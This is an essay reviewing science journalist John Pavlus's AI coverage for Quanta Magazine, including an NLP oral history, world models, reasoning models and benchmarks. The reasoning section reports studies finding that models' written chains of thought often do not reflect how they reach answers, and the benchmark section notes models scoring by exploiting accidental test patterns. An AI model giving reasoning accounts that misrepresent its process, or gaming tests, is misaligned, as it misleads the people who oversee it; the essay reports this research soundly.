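Most of his other AI articles from these years fall into two groups. Three that Quanta Magazine published in 2019 and 2020 cover neural networks as tools for other sciences. One is about cells, and another is about software that quickly analyses the surfaces of proteins. Researchers were already using that software to design defences against the virus that causes COVID-19. The third is about glass, whose molecules look as disordered as a liquid's. A neural network found hidden structure in their arrangement that may explain why glass is rigid.

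The second group consists of interviews with Hod Lipson, Iyad Rahwan and Melanie Mitchell. Lipson, of Columbia University, builds robots that he considers self-aware, and Pavlus assured his newsletter readers that "he's no crank". Rahwan studies how AI systems behave. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, was teaching high-school mathematics when the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* convinced her to go into AI. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she argues that machines won't think as people do until they can make analogies. The interview appeared three weeks after "Same or Different?" and has a similar subject, since an analogy also depends on seeing a relation between things that may look nothing alike.

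Pavlus also kept writing about mathematics. In March 2019 he reported that a number theorist had written 33 as the sum of three cubes, a problem that had been open for 64 years. That June he told his newsletter readers that an article he had written a few months earlier about a discovery had made him feel more alive at work than he had in almost a year. He probably meant the article about 33, so the piece that excited him most early in his AI coverage may not have been about AI. In December 2020 he wrote about the "busy beaver" game, in which players look for the longest-running computer program of a given size that eventually stops.

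### Reprints and a long break

Nautilus, another science magazine, lists four pieces by Pavlus, all with the same titles as his Quanta articles on proteins, glass, busy beavers and sameness. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) came out a day after the original, with almost the same text and with picture credits to Quanta. The other three are almost certainly reprints as well.

Two articles on his Scientific American page also match Quanta articles. *Melanie Mitchell on the Importance of Training AI to Recognize Analogies* (2021), from the Computing Research Association's newsletter, describes the Scientific American article on Mitchell as including an interview from Quanta. The piece on Ken Ono has a different title from Quanta's, but it covers the same story and is probably the same interview. According to Quanta's notes, Wired also reprinted the articles on Valiant, Mario and BERT, and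 The Atlantic reprinted the one on common sense. The Wired reprints may partly explain why his biographical notes mention that magazine.

After the Mitchell interview in July 2021, Quanta Magazine lists nothing by him until April 2024. In June 2023 he told his newsletter readers that he had taken a "2.5-year pandemic-motivated detour" in his career and hadn't been writing for the public. By that figure, the detour would have begun at the end of 2020, before his two articles of summer 2021 were published. Either he was still finishing those articles after it began or the figure is approximate.

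## What has he written about AI since 2024?

Pavlus published almost nothing between July 2021 and April 2024, so he wasn't reporting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The archive of his newsletter, Curious For A Living, has only two issues from those years. The first, in June 2023, was about who was worth reading on AI, so he was still following the subject. In the second, in February 2024, he analysed the 192 films he had seen the year before, imitating a list that the director Steven Soderbergh publishes every year. No other public work from this period has been found.

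He returned to Quanta on 25 April 2024. By mid-October 2026 he had published 16 more articles there, almost as many as in the six years before the break. Going by Quanta's lists and summaries, ten are about AI. Three aren't: an explainer on cryptography, an interview with David Dunning about mathematical notation, and a report on how many sloppy shuffles it takes to mix a deck of cards. The other three could count either way: an article on why humanoid robots still struggle with small tasks, and two interviews, one about computer-made proofs and one about language in the brain.

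His website also lists a commissioned white paper on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

### Explainers

Two of his first three articles after the break covered the basics. "What Is Machine Learning?" (July 2024) describes learning as trial and error, one small improvement at a time. "How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of" followed in September.

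An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Software calculates the numbers from large amounts of text, so that words that appear near the same words get similar lists. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "fur" and "vet", so their lists are closer to each other than either is to the list for "cement". The "sort of" in the title is fair, because the numbers record only how a word relates to other words. Ellie Pavlick made a similar point in 2020, when she told Pavlus that the word "apple" is not an apple.

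The cryptography explainer came out that November. In April 2025 he wrote a glossary of 19 AI terms, which Quanta Magazine published on the same day as his oral history of language research.

### Interviews

He ended his break with "Does AI Know What an Apple Is?", an interview with Pavlick, who tries to turn philosophical concepts such as "meaning" into ideas that researchers can test.

He then interviewed two scientists who connect physics and machine learning. Lenka Zdeborová (October 2024) studies learning algorithms as if they were physical materials. Physicists can predict a magnet's behavior without tracking every atom, and a neural network also has far too many parts to track individually. Miles Cranmer (February 2025) instead applies machine learning to science, and wants to speed up discovery by training models on many examples of basic science. Pavlus had covered machine learning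 in physics in 2020, when he wrote about a neural network that found hidden structure in glass.

In November 2025, Pavlus wrote about Marijn Heule, who turns mathematical statements into something like Sudoku puzzles and has computers solve them. Heule uses SAT solvers, programs that look for a set of true-or-false values that meets a long list of conditions. If a solver shows that no such set exists, this can prove the original statement. The method is closer to the subject of "Machines of the Infinite" than to machine learning, because satisfiability, the problem these programs solve, was the first that Stephen Cook showed to be NP-complete.

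In December 2025, Pavlus wrote about Ev Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who studies whether language is central to thought or a separate process. She has spent 15 years gathering evidence of a language network in the human brain, and she sees some parallels between it and language models.

### The oral history

Pavlus returned to ChatGPT's arrival two and a half years later in "When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field: An Oral History", which Quanta Magazine (2025) published in a special issue on AI and science. The field in the title is natural language processing (NLP), which tries to make human language manageable for computers. Pavlus wanted to know how it felt to work in NLP while large language models were taking it over.

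Pavlus spent four months reporting the oral history, according to Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025). He says there that readers had heard enough about results, and that he meant this article to be about "the personal stuff". Nineteen current and former NLP researchers tell the story in quotations edited for length and clarity, linked by short passages of narration. At least five of them had appeared in his 2019 and 2020 articles: Pavlick, Sam Bowman, Tal Linzen, Yejin Choi and Ray Mooney.

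The prologue starts in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and GPT. Few people foresaw how important it would become, and R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers his research team dismissing it as a passing fad. Bowman, who checked results submitted to benchmark leaderboards, noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas.

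Part one covers 2020 to 2022, when researchers disagreed about whether the models understood anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that they couldn't, and compared a language model to a very clever octopus that learns to imitate human messages without knowing anything about life on land. GPT-3 followed, more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and felt he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to show his group that it was only a "party trick", and had to admit it wasn't. Choi was more measured, judging GPT-2's common sense to be close to worthless and GPT-3's about two-thirds good.

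Part two is named after Chicxulub, the crater left by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and it begins with ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a major conference a week later, people asked whether it would be the last. Some doctoral students formed support groups. A student brought Christiane Fellbaum, who teaches at Princeton, a paper with her name on it. She leafed through it, trying to remember writing it, until the student started laughing and told her that ChatGPT had written it.

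In part three, which covers 2024 and 2025, the researchers argue about what their work has become. McCoy complains that they are now "LLM-ologists" more than scientists, because they study commercial models without access to the training data. Pavlick admits this but sees no way to understand language without explaining what these models do. When Choi showed that the latest GPT models got much worse at multiplying once the numbers had three or four digits, some colleagues reacted as if she had "hurt their baby". Linzen finds it confusing to have a scientific conversation with people who hold a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion.

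In the epilogue, Pavlus asks whether all this was a paradigm shift. Potts thinks it may have been, since questions that used to be central, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, have become peripheral. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen disagrees, because she thinks the principle has been the same since 2013, which is to learn from a lot of text and hope that it helps with something else. Pavlus doesn't choose between them, and in his introduction he says only that the field has changed "a lot".

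The headline is stronger than some of the testimony. Callison-Burch had his crisis over GPT-3, more than two years before ChatGPT, and Rogers doesn't think anyone has solved language. Nineteen people's accounts also can't show how common these experiences were. Several of the nineteen had commercial ties by 2025, including Bowman, who had moved to Anthropic, and Linzen and Pavlick, who worked for Google as well as a university. The article prints these jobs beside their names.

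There is little evidence of how other researchers received the article. In a Hacker News discussion, *When ChatGPT broke the field of NLP*, an anonymous academic who had worked in the area agreed that language models had made "a good chunk of historical research" obsolete. The academic still used VADER, an older program that rates how positive or negative a text is, because it costs far less to run. Pavlus invited readers to question him and another science writer, Ben Brubaker, on Reddit. He also discussed the article with Quanta Magazine's editor in chief, Samir Patel, in the magazine's podcast episode *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*.

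### World models

In September 2025 Pavlus wrote a short essay for Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, about a term that was becoming popular in AI laboratories. A world model is an AI system's simplified internal representation of its environment, which it can use to try out a decision before acting on it. Pavlus asks, without interviewing anyone, where the idea came from and whether today's systems have such models.

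Pavlus begins the history with Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who proposed in 1943 that an organism could carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU answered questions about a simulated table of blocks, but nobody could extend its handmade model to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach and declared that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the approach because they could build their own approximations from experience.

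When language models began to do things nobody had trained them for, such as playing the board game Othello, some prominent researchers concluded that the models must contain world models. Pavlus is sceptical, and says language models seem to learn "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that don't form a consistent picture and may contradict each other.

His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions in Manhattan. The model was nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when they closed 1 percent of the streets at random. A system with a consistent map could have found a way around the closures, so the model had probably learned a patchwork of local guesses.

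He is less fair to the other side when he says that researchers who look for an Othello board inside a language model find only fragments. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues reconstructed most of the board from the internal numbers of a small model trained on Othello moves, and when they altered those numbers, the model's choice of moves changed to match. That is more than fragments, though it doesn't prove that large chatbots have a coherent model of the world.

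Pavlus ends with a disagreement about how to build world models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that the models would emerge from enough video, simulation and other data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought they would require a new kind of system. Pavlus doesn't take a side, but he thinks the goal "may just be worth the hype".

### Is it reasoning?

Pavlus gives his own opinion most openly in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a first-person essay in Quanta Magazine from July 2026. He writes that he has been a science journalist for 20 years and has covered AI for half that time, but that the contradictory findings about reasoning models had given him "intellectual whiplash".

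A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Such models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed completely on some surprisingly simple tasks, and Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute had found that they used shortcuts on visual puzzles. Pavlus wanted to know how the same kind of model could have both these strengths and these weaknesses.

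He called Mitchell first. She told him that chains of thought do improve the answers, but that the text doesn't necessarily match what is going on inside the model, and that a lot of it can be cut. He then went through the evidence with other researchers:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced the correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer.
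- William Merrill and colleagues, then at New York University, found that rows of dots could do the work of a written chain of thought. Their models needed special training to use the dots, so the experiment shows that the words can be dispensable, not that they usually are.
- Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by several openly available models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

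Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Pavlus that the Apple results were wrong, that they came from a quirk in the training of obsolete models, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Pavlus concedes that findings about small, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are secret. Bubeck also told him that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its unit distance proof and that anyone could "go and look at it". But Pavlus points out that the company had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

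Kambhampati thinks a reasoning model does something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". The intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a good answer more likely to come next whether or not the words make sense. This would also explain why the models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training can reward whatever led to a correct one. Retrieval less obviously explains how a model could solve a problem that nobody had solved before, but Kambhampati thinks the model can combine familiar kinds of steps into a plausible new result, which someone then verifies.

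Pavlus finds this plausible but doesn't consider it settled. He thinks "reasoning" and "chain of thought" are "wishful mnemonics", a phrase Mitchell had introduced him to in 2024. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined it in 1976 for the habit of naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it understands. Pavlus is willing to use such terms the way people use "horsepower", without taking them literally.

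Pavlus also interviewed Pavel Izmailov, who works at both New York University and Anthropic. Izmailov doubted that the usual training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. "I mean, maybe it will," he added, but he put the chances at "not very high". *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, NYU's notice about the essay, quotes only the second half of that remark.

The Quanta Podcast released a 38-minute episode with the same title on 11 August 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Quanta Science Podcast*, Patel usually talks to the magazine's writers and editors, so Pavlus was probably the guest. But the magazine's episode list doesn't name him, and neither does Kambhampati's list of media coverage at Arizona State University, which includes the episode.

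### Benchmarks again

In early November 2026, the newest article on Pavlus's author page was *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. It is about what can be learned about an AI system from its test scores, a subject Pavlus first explored when writing about BERT in 2019. Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they helped the field despite their flaws.

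In his introduction, Pavlus calls benchmarks the "rulers" of AI because they both measure and govern the field. He gives two examples. In 1987, a speech recognition test showed that the most advanced AI could do no better than simple statistical methods, which helped bring on an "AI winter". In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and deep learning took off.

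He overstates the length of the AI winter, though, when he says that interest and funding declined for the 25 years in between. Machine learning grew a great deal in that time, and he himself had written about Watson and Google's self-driving cars before the ImageNet result.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the mistake was that machine-learning researchers put their tests on the internet and competed for higher scores. Statisticians advise locking test data in a vault, because a test is only reliable if nobody has adjusted a model to suit it.

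If 1,000 programs guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, their average score will be about 50 percent, but the best will probably get around 55 percent by luck. Anyone who looks only at the top of the leaderboard will mistake this luck for progress. Hardt writes that by this logic benchmarks shouldn't have worked, but that they did.

Hardt (2025) also describes other complaints from critics, including that models can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the test data, which makes their scores misleading, especially in comparisons between humans and machines. BERT did this in the argument test that Pavlus described in 2019.
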